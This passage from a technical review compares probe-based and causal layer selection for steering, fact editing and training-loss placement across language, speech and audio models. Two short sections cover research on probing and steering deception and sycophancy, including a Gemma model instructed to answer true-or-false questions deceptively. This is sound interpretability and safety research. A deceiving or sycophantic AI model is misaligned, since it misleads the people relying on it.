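Wang and colleagues make the strongest claim against choosing a layer by probe accuracy. They used 375 texts, recordings and images that express five emotions. They trained emotion probes on the recordings and on the images, tested them on the texts, and averaged the two accuracies at each layer. To measure steering in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they steered each of the 28 layers in turn towards joy, anger or sadness, generated 16,800 texts, and had a small emotion classifier score them. They repeated the layer-by-layer comparison in two other models.

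| Model | Layers | Best layer to probe | Best layer to steer | Gap | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 9 | 0.36 |

Layer numbering starts at 0, so layer 27 is the last in Qwen. Wang and colleagues conclude that reading and steering happen at different layers. They also note that the best steering layer is always between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best probing layer can be almost anywhere.

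Phi-4 and MiniCPM, like Qwen, meet the distance criterion for a mismatch but not the correlation criterion. All three correlations are positive, so layers that were better to probe also tended to be better to steer. The narrow band of good steering layers could be a coincidence, since three layers placed at random, one in each network, would fall within a band this narrow about 17% of the time.

In Qwen, the seven-layer gap between the best layer to probe and the best layer to steer exaggerates the disagreement. The probe reaches 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20, the best layer to steer. Someone who chose the first layer to reach that threshold, instead of the peak, would have found the right layer.

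The two curves also measure different things. One shows how well an emotion probe transfers from sound and images to text, using states averaged over all tokens. The other shows how joyful, angry or sad the model's own writing becomes. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) match the two measures more closely. They ask a language model to rate how happy or sad a story is after each sentence, train linear probes to predict these ratings from the model's states, and steer the states to change the same ratings.

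### What the 26-fold difference compares

Wang and colleagues report that, in a test with 30 prompts, steering in the right region of Qwen was about 26 times as effective as steering at the best layer to probe. The effect in the table is the rise in the classifier's probability of joy.

| Layers steered | Effect | 95% interval | Effect of a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
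| 18 only | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 only | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

The ratio of 26 compares steering at four layers with steering at one, layer 27. The four-layer effect is 3.6 times the effect at layer 18 alone, which is roughly what one would expect from steering at four layers instead of one. The effect at layer 18 is about 7 times the effect at layer 27, but the intervals for both effects contain zero. A matched comparison would have steered four late layers too.

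The layer-by-layer sweep gives better evidence that position matters, because it used 100 texts for each combination of layer, emotion and strength. The joy effect peaked at 0.194 at layer 18 and was close to zero at layers 25 to 27. The strongest pairs of layers to steer also came from the middle of the network, such as layers 14 and 18.

Layer 27 is the last layer, which may explain the null result there. Steering at that layer can change the output only by directly raising or lowering the scores of particular tokens. The direction came from states averaged over whole inputs, and there is no reason to expect it to line up with the output weights of joyful words.

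Wang and colleagues explain it by timing. They used the model's final matrix to convert each layer's state into token scores, and found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 at layer 23. In their view, steering works when the representation is stable but the output word is not yet fixed. They place the steering peak at layer 19, just before the probe levels off at layer 20. However, the peak in their data is at layer 18, 19 or 20, depending on the steering strength and on how they combine the results, so it is uncertain whether steering peaks before the probe levels off.

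The results also hold mainly for joy. When GPT-5.5 judged the texts from 150 prompts under four-layer steering, the effect was 0.246 for joy but only about 0.02 for sadness and for anger.

Four-layer steering towards joy also worked in Phi-4-Multimodal, with an effect of 0.415. In MiniCPM, steering at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 had an effect of 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122. So the recommended region did not work in one of the three models. This result also casts doubt on MiniCPM's steering peak at layer 19, since steering at layers on both sides of it had no detectable effect on joy.

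### A formula that cannot predict a later peak

Wang and colleagues propose a two-factor model to predict the best steering layer from the probe curve:

steer(l) ∝ max(0, probe(l) − θ) × max(0, l_max − l − τ)

Here l_max is the index of the last layer. The first factor is positive when probe accuracy exceeds a threshold θ. The second is the number of remaining layers minus a minimum τ. A good steering layer should therefore contain information a probe can read and leave enough later layers to act on the steering.

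They chose θ and τ separately for each model to fit the measured peak. The formula gave layer 20 in Qwen, which matched the measured peak, and layer 16 in Phi-4, where the measured peak was at 15. These matches are weak evidence, because each fit used two adjustable parameters to reproduce one number. In Phi-4, the fitted τ is 14 and the last layer is 31, so the second factor is zero from layer 17 onwards, and the predicted peak is at the last layer where the formula allows any effect.

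In MiniCPM, the formula predicted layer 10, nine layers before the measured peak. No choice of θ and τ could have brought the prediction closer, because probe accuracy peaks at layer 10. After that layer, the first factor can't be larger and the second only shrinks, so their product can't peak later. Wang and colleagues suggest that the formula is missing a third factor, the minimum depth at which steering works in a given architecture.

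### Layers that read equally well but steer differently

Sadeghi and Becker measured probing and steering at ten depths in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). They measured the steering effect for truthfulness as the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one, and for sentiment as the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was". The table gives results for five of the ten depths in Llama, which has 32 layers.

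| Layer | Truthfulness, AUROC | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

From three-eighths of the way through the network onward, probe scores varied by at most 0.04 for each concept and model, while steering effects often changed severalfold. In Llama, a probe at layer 28 detected truthfulness almost as well as one at layer 10, but steering at layer 28 had about 2% of the effect. Each layer had its own limit on side effects, which makes comparisons between layers less exact. But for truthfulness in Llama, the limit was higher at layer 28 than at layer 4, so a stricter limit doesn't explain the weak effect at layer 28.

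The best layer for steering also depends on the behaviour. For sentiment, it was layer 28 in both Llama and Qwen, well outside the band that Wang and colleagues recommend. Sentiment may differ from truthfulness because steering at a late layer can directly raise the score of a word like "great", whereas no particular set of words makes an answer true.

Probe scores barely differ among the later layers, but steering at the layer with the highest score would still have worked fairly well. The last column below is derived from the published effects.

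| Model and concept | Best layer to probe | Best layer to steer | Share of the best steering effect at the probe's layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, truthfulness | 14 | 10 | 73% |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 16 | 14 | 94% |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 24 | 21 | 68% |
| Llama, sentiment | 14 | 28 | 75% |
| Qwen, sentiment | 18 | 28 | 77% |
| Gemma, sentiment | 21 | 24 | 76% |

For sentiment, the best layer to probe and the best layer to steer are 14 layers apart in Llama and 10 apart in Qwen, but steering at the best layer to probe still produces about three-quarters of the effect of steering at the best layer.

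### Speech models in which the probe's answer changes and the errors remain

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tested whether steering could reduce the gap in speech recognition errors between groups of speakers. They used three models, Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, each with 24 encoder layers. They pushed each model's internal states for recordings from a group with more errors towards its states for a group with fewer, and measured the word error rate before and after.

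For gender in Whisper, the Spearman correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit across layers was 0.004. The probe did best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the probe did best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. Bourrel and colleagues conclude that probes can narrow the search for the best steering layer in some settings but don't give a general rule for finding it.

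The near-zero result in Whisper may be weak evidence about probes. Error rates for male and female speakers differed by only 0.76 percentage points before steering, so there was little to improve and the steering curve could be mostly noise. In HuBERT, the gap between teenagers and people in their forties was 9.9 points. The positive result is also uncertain, because its p-value of 0.0014 was calculated as if neighbouring layers were independent. The pushes had a fixed length instead of one scaled to the state, although the researchers tried several strengths at each layer and compared the best results.

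They also trained probes on later layers to see whether a push had moved the recordings towards the target group. The table compares three of the 22 settings they selected for a closer test.

| Model and push | Recordings the probe assigns to the target group | Change in word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2, male to female | 8.1% → 99.9% | +0.12 points |
| Whisper, gender | 5.5% → 99.9% | −0.24 points |
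| HuBERT, Spanish to English speakers | 2.8% → 47.2% | −0.68 points |

The push that moved the fewest recordings across the probe's decision boundary reduced errors the most, although this result comes from only 36 recordings. In Wav2Vec2, the probe classified nearly every male recording as female one layer after the push, yet the error rate rose slightly.

In Wav2Vec2, the probe at the last encoder layer assigned 39.7% of the recordings to the target group without steering and 40.6% with it. The layers after the steered one had removed most of the effect of steering on the probe, which resembles self-repair. A probe placed right after a steered layer would not detect this.

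Fading can't explain all the weak results. In Whisper, the push survived to the last encoder layer, where the target share rose from 5.1% to 96.5%, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 points, about a third of the small gender gap. Nine of the 22 settings had intervals entirely below zero, and none reduced the error rate by as much as one point. Since the researchers picked these settings after an exploratory search, even the modest gains may be smaller on new data.

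### Why the best probe direction can be a poor push

A probe may also lead to poor steering at a good layer, because its direction is the wrong one to push along. Let Δμ be the average state with the concept minus the average state without it, and let Σ be the covariance of the states within each group. A probe with weights w separates the group averages by w · Δμ, while its scores within a group have variance wᵀΣw. The best linear probe makes the separation large relative to the spread, so it maximises

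(w · Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The solution is w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, the *covariance-adjusted discriminant*. It points in the same direction as the mean difference Δμ only in special cases, such as when the states vary equally and independently in all directions.

For example, suppose the state has two coordinates, x and y. The concept raises the average of x by 2 and doesn't change the average of y. Within each group, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both vary with the topic of the text. The mean difference is (2, 0). The discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of y from x removes much of the variation due to topic. If the states are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.99 for the discriminant and 0.92 for the mean difference.

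A push of length 1 along the discriminant raises x by 0.78 and lowers y by 0.62, although texts with the concept don't have a lower y on average. If the later layers use only x, this push has an effect of 0.78, compared with 1 for a push of the same length along the mean difference. If they use x − 0.8y instead, as the best probe does, the discriminant has the larger effect, 1.28 compared with 1. The geometry explains why the two directions differ, but only an experiment can show which steers better.

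There is still a reason to expect the mean difference to do well. If π is the share of examples with the concept, the covariance of all the states together is Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ. Multiplying this by the best probe gives

(Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ) Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

The left side is the average direction in which states move as the probe's score rises, and the right side is a multiple of the mean difference, Δμ. So natural states with higher probe scores differ along Δμ rather than along the probe's weights. Pushing a state along Δμ therefore imitates a change that ordinary inputs produce.

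Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between the two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A larger λ brings the direction closer to the mean difference. In the example, λ = 1 gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.4). λ must also be above zero when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because the estimate of Σ then has no inverse.

At the main layer in each model, probes worked best when λ was about one to three times the average variance per dimension. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction with λ equal to the average variance steered 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference at the same side effect. In Gemma, the mean difference was a poor probe for truthfulness, with an AUROC of about 0.60, but it still steered the model. Across ten depths, the best steering direction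 was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The rule for counting these cases allowed the ranges of near-best directions for steering and probing to overlap.

Sadeghi and Becker predicted the shape of the steering curve by assuming that only the part of a push along Δμ affects behaviour. Across 14 directions, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. The prediction was too low for some of the directions in between, so other parts of the push can also affect behaviour.

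The mean difference outperformed the best probe less consistently for sentiment. At first, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better than the mean difference. But the probe used long excerpts of reviews, while the steering prompts used only their first 24 words. When both used the same text, the direction at the average variance steered only 22–54% as strongly as the mean difference, and the gain from an intermediate direction disappeared in two of the three models.

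Bajwa and Poesio found an exception to the preference for mean differences. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on deception, awareness of high stakes and sycophancy, and chose the layers for detection and steering separately. Logistic regression was best at detecting deception and high stakes, while the mean difference was best at steering them. The reverse was true for sycophancy, apparently in part because of the training data. The best layer for steering could be well before the best layer for detection, and the best choice varied with the behaviour. They measured steering both by the model's judgement of a text and by the behaviour it showed, and the two measures sometimes gave opposite results.

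### Features a probe weights and features that change the answer

Within a single state, the features a probe reads can also differ from the features that influence the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* studies a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B while the model is instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split the state into 16,384 features. It then ranks the features twice, by how closely their directions match the probe's weights and by the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False".

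The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. The overlap in the top 200 is far more than the 2.4 expected by chance, but still only 11%. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.10. The next test was to remove 16 features at a time and count how often the answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Highest by match with the probe's weights | 6.1% |
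| Highest by gradient | 5.4% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The gradient ranking did no better than the probe ranking, so the low overlap between them doesn't mean that only one of them contains the causes. Neither ranking accounts for how active a feature is, and removing a feature that rarely fires has little effect, however large its gradient or close its match with the probe.

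The most effective set came from the probe, once the researchers took activations into account. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers. In a test on 800 statements, removing features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features therefore affect which answer the model tends to give, but removing them doesn't make it more honest.

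## Tests of whether either measurement shows which layers to edit or train

Editing and training change a network's weights, so a badly chosen layer affects every later run, whereas steering and ablation change activations only during a single run. Researchers have tested layer rankings for both editing and training. One causal score gave almost no information about which layer to edit to change a fact, while another identified good layers for an extra training loss.

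### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model, recalls facts such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added noise with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings to the subject of a prompt, then restored saved activations one state at a time, at every token and layer. A state's tracing effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of the right answer.

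Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. The effect of restoring a state also peaked in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is expected because the model produces its answer there.

Meng and colleagues then restored updates instead of states, several neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, feed-forward updates recovered up to 6.6 points and attention updates only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that a fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle layers.

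### Rewriting one fact

Meng and colleagues test this account with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the model's weights. A feed-forward network computes the activations of its hidden neurons, k, and multiplies them by a matrix W to get its update. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which k is the *key*, identifying the subject, and Wk is the *value*, containing what the model recalls about the subject. To change the model's location for the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps.

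It first computes the key k\* for "Space Needle" by averaging the neurons' activations at the last subject token over several texts that end with the name. It then searches by gradient descent for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when v\* replaces the feed-forward update at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the Space Needle stays a tower. Finally, ROME changes W so that k\* retrieves v\*:

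W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. The added matrix is one column times one row, which is what "rank one" means. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

For example, if C is the identity matrix and k\* is (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value, while one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change.

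Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they generalized best to rephrased prompts at layer 18, within the range they had identified by tracing. They took this as confirmation that tracing finds where facts are stored. However, the editing and tracing results were both averages over many facts, and two broad peaks in the middle layers can easily coincide.

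### A test on 652 separate facts

Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing predicts edit success for individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. If tracing shows where to edit, those facts should be harder to change by editing layer 6 than facts whose tracing effect peaks at layer 6.

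For each fact and layer, they computed the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored five adjacent feed-forward updates. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at layer 6 and at eight other layers from 1 to 28, and measured

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means the edit raised it all the way to certainty.

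At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts with larger tracing effects at that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the results from all layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect, with a separate slope for each layer, raised this to 94.8%.

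### When nearly every edit succeeds

These percentages should be interpreted cautiously because ROME nearly always succeeded. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Scores this close to the maximum left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain.

The ceiling also changes what the 94.7% means. Eight layers have average scores between 96% and 100%, so nearly all of the variance between layers must come from layer 28, where the errors reported for the regressions imply an average score near zero. For this editing method and this score, the effect of layer choice therefore means little more than that edits to the last layer score badly.

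Tracing could help more with other scores and editing methods. The paraphrase score measures whether the edit carries over to rephrased prompts, and the overall score also accounts for damage to similar subjects. MEMIT spreads its change over several layers, and constrained fine-tuning is ordinary training with a limit on how much each weight can change.

| Method and score | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing | Added by tracing |
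|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, rewrite | 94.7% | 94.8% | 0.1 points |
| Fine-tuning one layer, rewrite | 75.6% | 75.8% | 0.2 points |
| MEMIT on five layers, rewrite | 67.7% | 67.8% | 0.1 points |
| ROME, overall | 62.0% | 62.9% | 0.9 points |
| ROME, paraphrase | 27.9% | 30.3% | 2.4 points |

The ceiling may have hidden a small relation, since tracing adds 2.4 points for paraphrases. It can't have hidden a large one, because with fine-tuning about a quarter of the variance is unexplained, and tracing accounts for almost none of it. The added points also needn't mean that tracing identifies the right layer, since a negative relation would add points too. With the overall score, the relation was somewhat negative at most layers.

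Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL and with a second dataset. Tracing added only 0.2 points for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where it should have been most informative.

### Why an edit can work where the fact is not

As an explanation, Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers write. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the conjecture in the original tracing study. If any middle layer could store a fact, finding the one that does gives no reason to edit there.

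They find this hypothesis surprising because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones. They cite a 2021 study of BERT as evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, while Meng and colleagues cite research from the same year as evidence that exchanging layers changes little. The experiments by Lad and colleagues described earlier support both claims to some degree, since swapping neighbouring middle layers did little harm but interfering with the first layer was catastrophic.

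Hase and colleagues also tried to bring editing closer to tracing. In *Fact Forcing*, they add noise to the subject and edit the model until it gives the true answer anyway. The edit has no practical use, but it has the same input and target as tracing. Tracing now added 3.2 points when they fine-tuned five layers and 2.7 when they fine-tuned one, but only 0.3 with ROME. They attribute the improvement to the noisy input, because changing the target answer or lowering its probability had made no difference. Even for this edit, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose where to edit.

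Tracing added at most 0.3 points for any of the four editing methods when GPT-J was edited to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. Localisation might seem more useful for erasing a fact than for inserting one, since one would have to find the fact to remove it.

### Choosing one layer for all facts

People who edit models usually choose one layer or block of layers for all facts. A score that can't tell facts apart could still be a reasonable guide to this choice. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested this in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B.

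They first edited every fact at every layer to measure the gain from choosing a separate layer for each fact, which was usually very small. On one set of questions, GPT-2 XL scored 1.000 with the best layer for each fact and 0.999 with the best single layer for all of them. Even these small gaps are probably overestimates, because choosing the best of many layers after seeing the results favours layers that scored well by chance. So Hase and colleagues may have found no per-fact relation partly because there was little to predict.

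The largest gaps were on a dataset of biographies, where tracing was also a poor guide to which layers to edit. The scores below show how often the edited model gave the new text.

| Model, biographies | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

Datta and colleagues propose choosing the layer by gradients instead. For each fact in a small sample, they compute how the loss on the old answer and the loss on the new answer change with a layer's weights, and take the dot product:

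score(l) = Σ g_old(l) · g_new(l)

A layer scores high if small changes to its weights affect both answers strongly and in similar ways. On GPT-2 XL, editing the layers chosen this way gave overall scores 1.94% higher on average than editing those chosen by tracing. In Gemma, the rate of successful rewrites was up to 19.2% higher. The same study found that tracing is better than random selection for choosing one layer to edit for all facts, though it does worse than this score and takes more computation.

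Average profiles also roughly agree in masked diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that tracing again identified early-to-middle feed-forward networks at the last subject token, and that edits worked best in a similar range of layers. The two ranges didn't match exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying out edits.

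Choosing a good layer didn't guarantee a successful edit either. In these models, edits succeeded when the new answer was a single token but failed more often as it got longer. Park and Jo traced the failures to how the models generate text. ROME-style methods optimise the edit for a fully masked answer, but the models fill in longer answers in stages, so some words are already in place while others are still masked. Including those partly filled stages in the optimisation restored much of the performance without changing the layer.

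Some editing methods use neither kind of measurement. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) describes choosing the layer whose feed-forward network responds most strongly to the new fact, then editing that layer and the two layers next to it. The comparison of activations and contributions in ResNet-50 showed that a strong response is not evidence that a layer drives the output.

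For unlearning, causal scores may find the wrong part of the mechanism. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact and write it into the residual stream from components that extract it for the answer. When the researchers used causal tracing or attribution patching to decide what to edit, they changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. They argue that this makes edits and unlearning less robust, presumably because the fact remains and other prompts may still bring it out. This comparison of weights can't show that their own selection is better, because they defined it as the lookup components.

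### Choosing layers for an extra training loss

AG-REPA, a study of audio generation by Zhang and colleagues, is the clearest case where selecting layers by a causal score worked better than selecting them by an information score. Their model turns noise into speech or other sounds in many small steps. At each step, a 24-layer transformer predicts a velocity v, which is how fast and in what direction the sample should move.

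Such models learn faster with *representation alignment*, an extra loss that pushes the state at a chosen layer towards the features a pretrained teacher network computes from the same recording. The teacher is Whisper for speech and BEATs for other audio. Researchers usually choose the layer by trial and error or by its depth.

Zhang and colleagues scored the layers in two ways. The information score is the similarity between a layer's state and the teacher's features:

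similarity(l) = average of cos(P(h̄(l)), T(x))

Here h̄(l) is the layer state averaged over time and normalised, T(x) is the teacher's output for recording x, and P is a learned projection into the teacher's space. The causal score, which they call forward-only gate ablation, measures how far the velocity moves when they skip layer k:

ablation score(k) = average of ‖v without layer k − v‖ / (‖v‖ + ε)

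The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A score of 0.167 means skipping the layer changes the velocity by about 17% of its length. The table lists the top three layers on each score for two configurations of the model. Configuration B adds tokens computed from BEATs features to the input.

| Configuration and data | Most similar to the teacher | Largest ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| A, speech | 24 (0.323), 18 (0.293), 17 (0.293) | 1 (0.167), 9 (0.070), 5 (0.059) |
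| A, other audio | 20 (0.180), 21 (0.174), 19 (0.168) | 1 (0.140), 21 (0.060), 9 (0.056) |
| B, speech | 23 (0.318), 22 (0.314), 24 (0.309) | 1 (0.192), 2 (0.109), 7 (0.085) |
| B, other audio | 14 (0.218), 13 (0.212), 15 (0.207) | 1 (0.164), 7 (0.094), 2 (0.083) |

They call this mismatch the *store-contribute dissociation*. To find out which ranking is the better guide, they trained configuration B with the extra loss on different sets of layers. They scored the results by Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which compares the statistics of generated and real recordings, and a lower score is better.

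| Layers with the extra loss | Reason for the choice | Speech FAD | Other audio FAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 1.84 | 3.45 |
| 5, 14, 19 | Random | 1.75 | 3.32 |
| 22, 23, 24 | Highest similarity to Whisper | 1.68 | 3.21 |
| 4, 8, 12 | Fixed spacing | 1.45 | 2.88 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Shallowest | 1.36 | 2.68 |
| 1, 2, 4 | Largest gradients | 1.35 | 2.71 |
| 1, 2, 7 | Largest ablation scores | 1.29 | 2.56 |

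The layers with the highest ablation scores gave a reduction of 0.55 for speech, more than three times the 0.16 from the layers most similar to Whisper. They also learned faster, reaching a speech FAD of 1.5 after 220,000 steps instead of 720,000. Finding them added less than 0.5% to the training time, because the researchers measured the ablation scores only during the first 5,000 steps. The ranking changed little after that.

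### What the similarity score can and cannot show

The result is good evidence against aligning the layers that already resemble the teacher most. It is weaker evidence about the layers that hold the most information, because similarity to the teacher measures neither mutual information nor usable information. Zhang and colleagues trained the projection P at the network's input, froze it and applied it to every layer. This scores all the layers on the same scale, but a layer that holds the teacher's features in different directions will score low even if a newly trained linear probe could recover them perfectly. Averaging over time also removes any information about when a sound occurs.

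The two scores also measure different things, since similarity describes a layer's state and ablation tests the effect of removing a layer's update. As in the six-layer example earlier, it would be fairer to compare the ablation score with the gain in similarity from one layer to the next.

Layer 21 is in the top three on both scores for other audio in configuration A, so a layer can both resemble the teacher and affect the output. If the two rankings were unrelated, the top threes would be expected to share 1.5 layers in total across the table's four rows, and they share one. These lists therefore suggest that the rankings have little to do with each other, but not that layers with more information matter less. Zhang and colleagues also caution that deep layers are not always inactive.

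The training comparison also lacks a run on layers 13 to 15, which are the most similar to the teacher for other audio in this configuration. Its high-similarity run used layers 22 to 24, which are the most similar to Whisper. The 3.21 result for other audio therefore does not test the information score for that kind of sound.

### How much of the gain is depth

Choosing layers 1 to 3 without measuring anything would have reached a speech FAD of 1.36, achieving 87% of the improvement obtained with the ablation scores. It is also unsurprising that the first layer ranked highest, since removing the first layer severely damages language models too.

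The remaining difference is small and partly due to how the layers were weighted. Zhang and colleagues weighted the extra loss in proportion to the ablation scores, so layer 1 received about half the weight. With equal weights on the same three layers, speech FAD was 1.32. With proportional weights on only the top two, which for speech are layers 1 and 2, it was 1.31, so adding the third layer improved it by about 0.02. These FAD values are averages of three training runs, too few for a reliable significance test. Human listeners rated the speech 4.12 out of 5 with the ablation-chosen layers and 4.05 with layers 1 to 3, a difference about as large as the standard errors.

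Depth can't be the whole explanation even in this model, because the extra loss worked better at layer 8 alone (1.58) than at layer 4 alone (1.65). Better evidence comes from three other audio generators. Zhang and colleagues measured the ablation scores again for each one and compared the layers chosen from those scores with layers 1 to 3.

| Model | No extra loss | Layers 1 to 3 | Highest ablation scores | Share of the gain from layers 1 to 3 |
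|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, speech | 1.84 | 1.36 | 1.29 | 87% |
| F5-TTS | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.15 | 37% |
| Voicebox | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.95 | 32% |
| CosyVoice | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 19% |

In F5-TTS, a text-to-speech model, training on the shallow layers lowered FAD by 0.11, while training on the ablation-chosen layers lowered it by 0.30. A rule based on depth alone would have missed most of the benefit in all three models. Zhang and colleagues explain that the most influential layers vary with the architecture and the input tokens. But this comparison tests ablation scores only against depth. Nobody trained these three models on the layers most similar to a teacher, so the direct evidence that a causal score works better than an information score comes from one model.

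### Why a causal score helped with training but not with editing

The two results are consistent if causal tracing counts as a measure of information, as Hase and colleagues treat it. Both studies would then show that the layers holding the information are poor places to intervene. However, Hase and colleagues also tried a removal score, which measures how much of the answer's probability disappears when feed-forward updates at the subject are set to zero. This score predicted edit success no better than tracing did.

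The tasks are a more likely explanation. ROME searches for whatever value at the chosen layer will produce the new answer, so the search can make up for a poor choice of layer, and edits succeed at nearly every layer. An alignment loss instead pushes the state towards the same teacher features at any layer, and whether this improves the sound depends on what the rest of the network does with them. Its gradient can train only the chosen layer and those before it, and only the layers after it can use the result, which leaves just two at layer 22 of 24. This would favour early layers whatever their ablation scores, which fits the results for the main audio model better than those for the other three.

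Another difference between the studies is that Hase and colleagues wanted a score that varies from fact to fact, whereas Zhang and colleagues wanted one set of layers for a whole model. The closest match in editing is Datta and colleagues' comparison, in which tracing worked better than random choice but worse than a gradient score.

Gradients did fairly well in both settings, which makes sense because editing and training change weights, and these gradients estimate the effect of a small change to the weights. In the main audio model, the layers with the largest gradients came within 0.06 of those chosen by ablation. But the results depend on how the gradient score is computed. Datta and colleagues also tested SaLEM, an older gradient method for choosing where to edit. When they used a variant of ROME to edit biographies in GPT-2 XL, the layer SaLEM chose scored 0.494 overall, compared with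 0.717 for the layer chosen by tracing and 0.733 for the layer chosen by their own gradient score.
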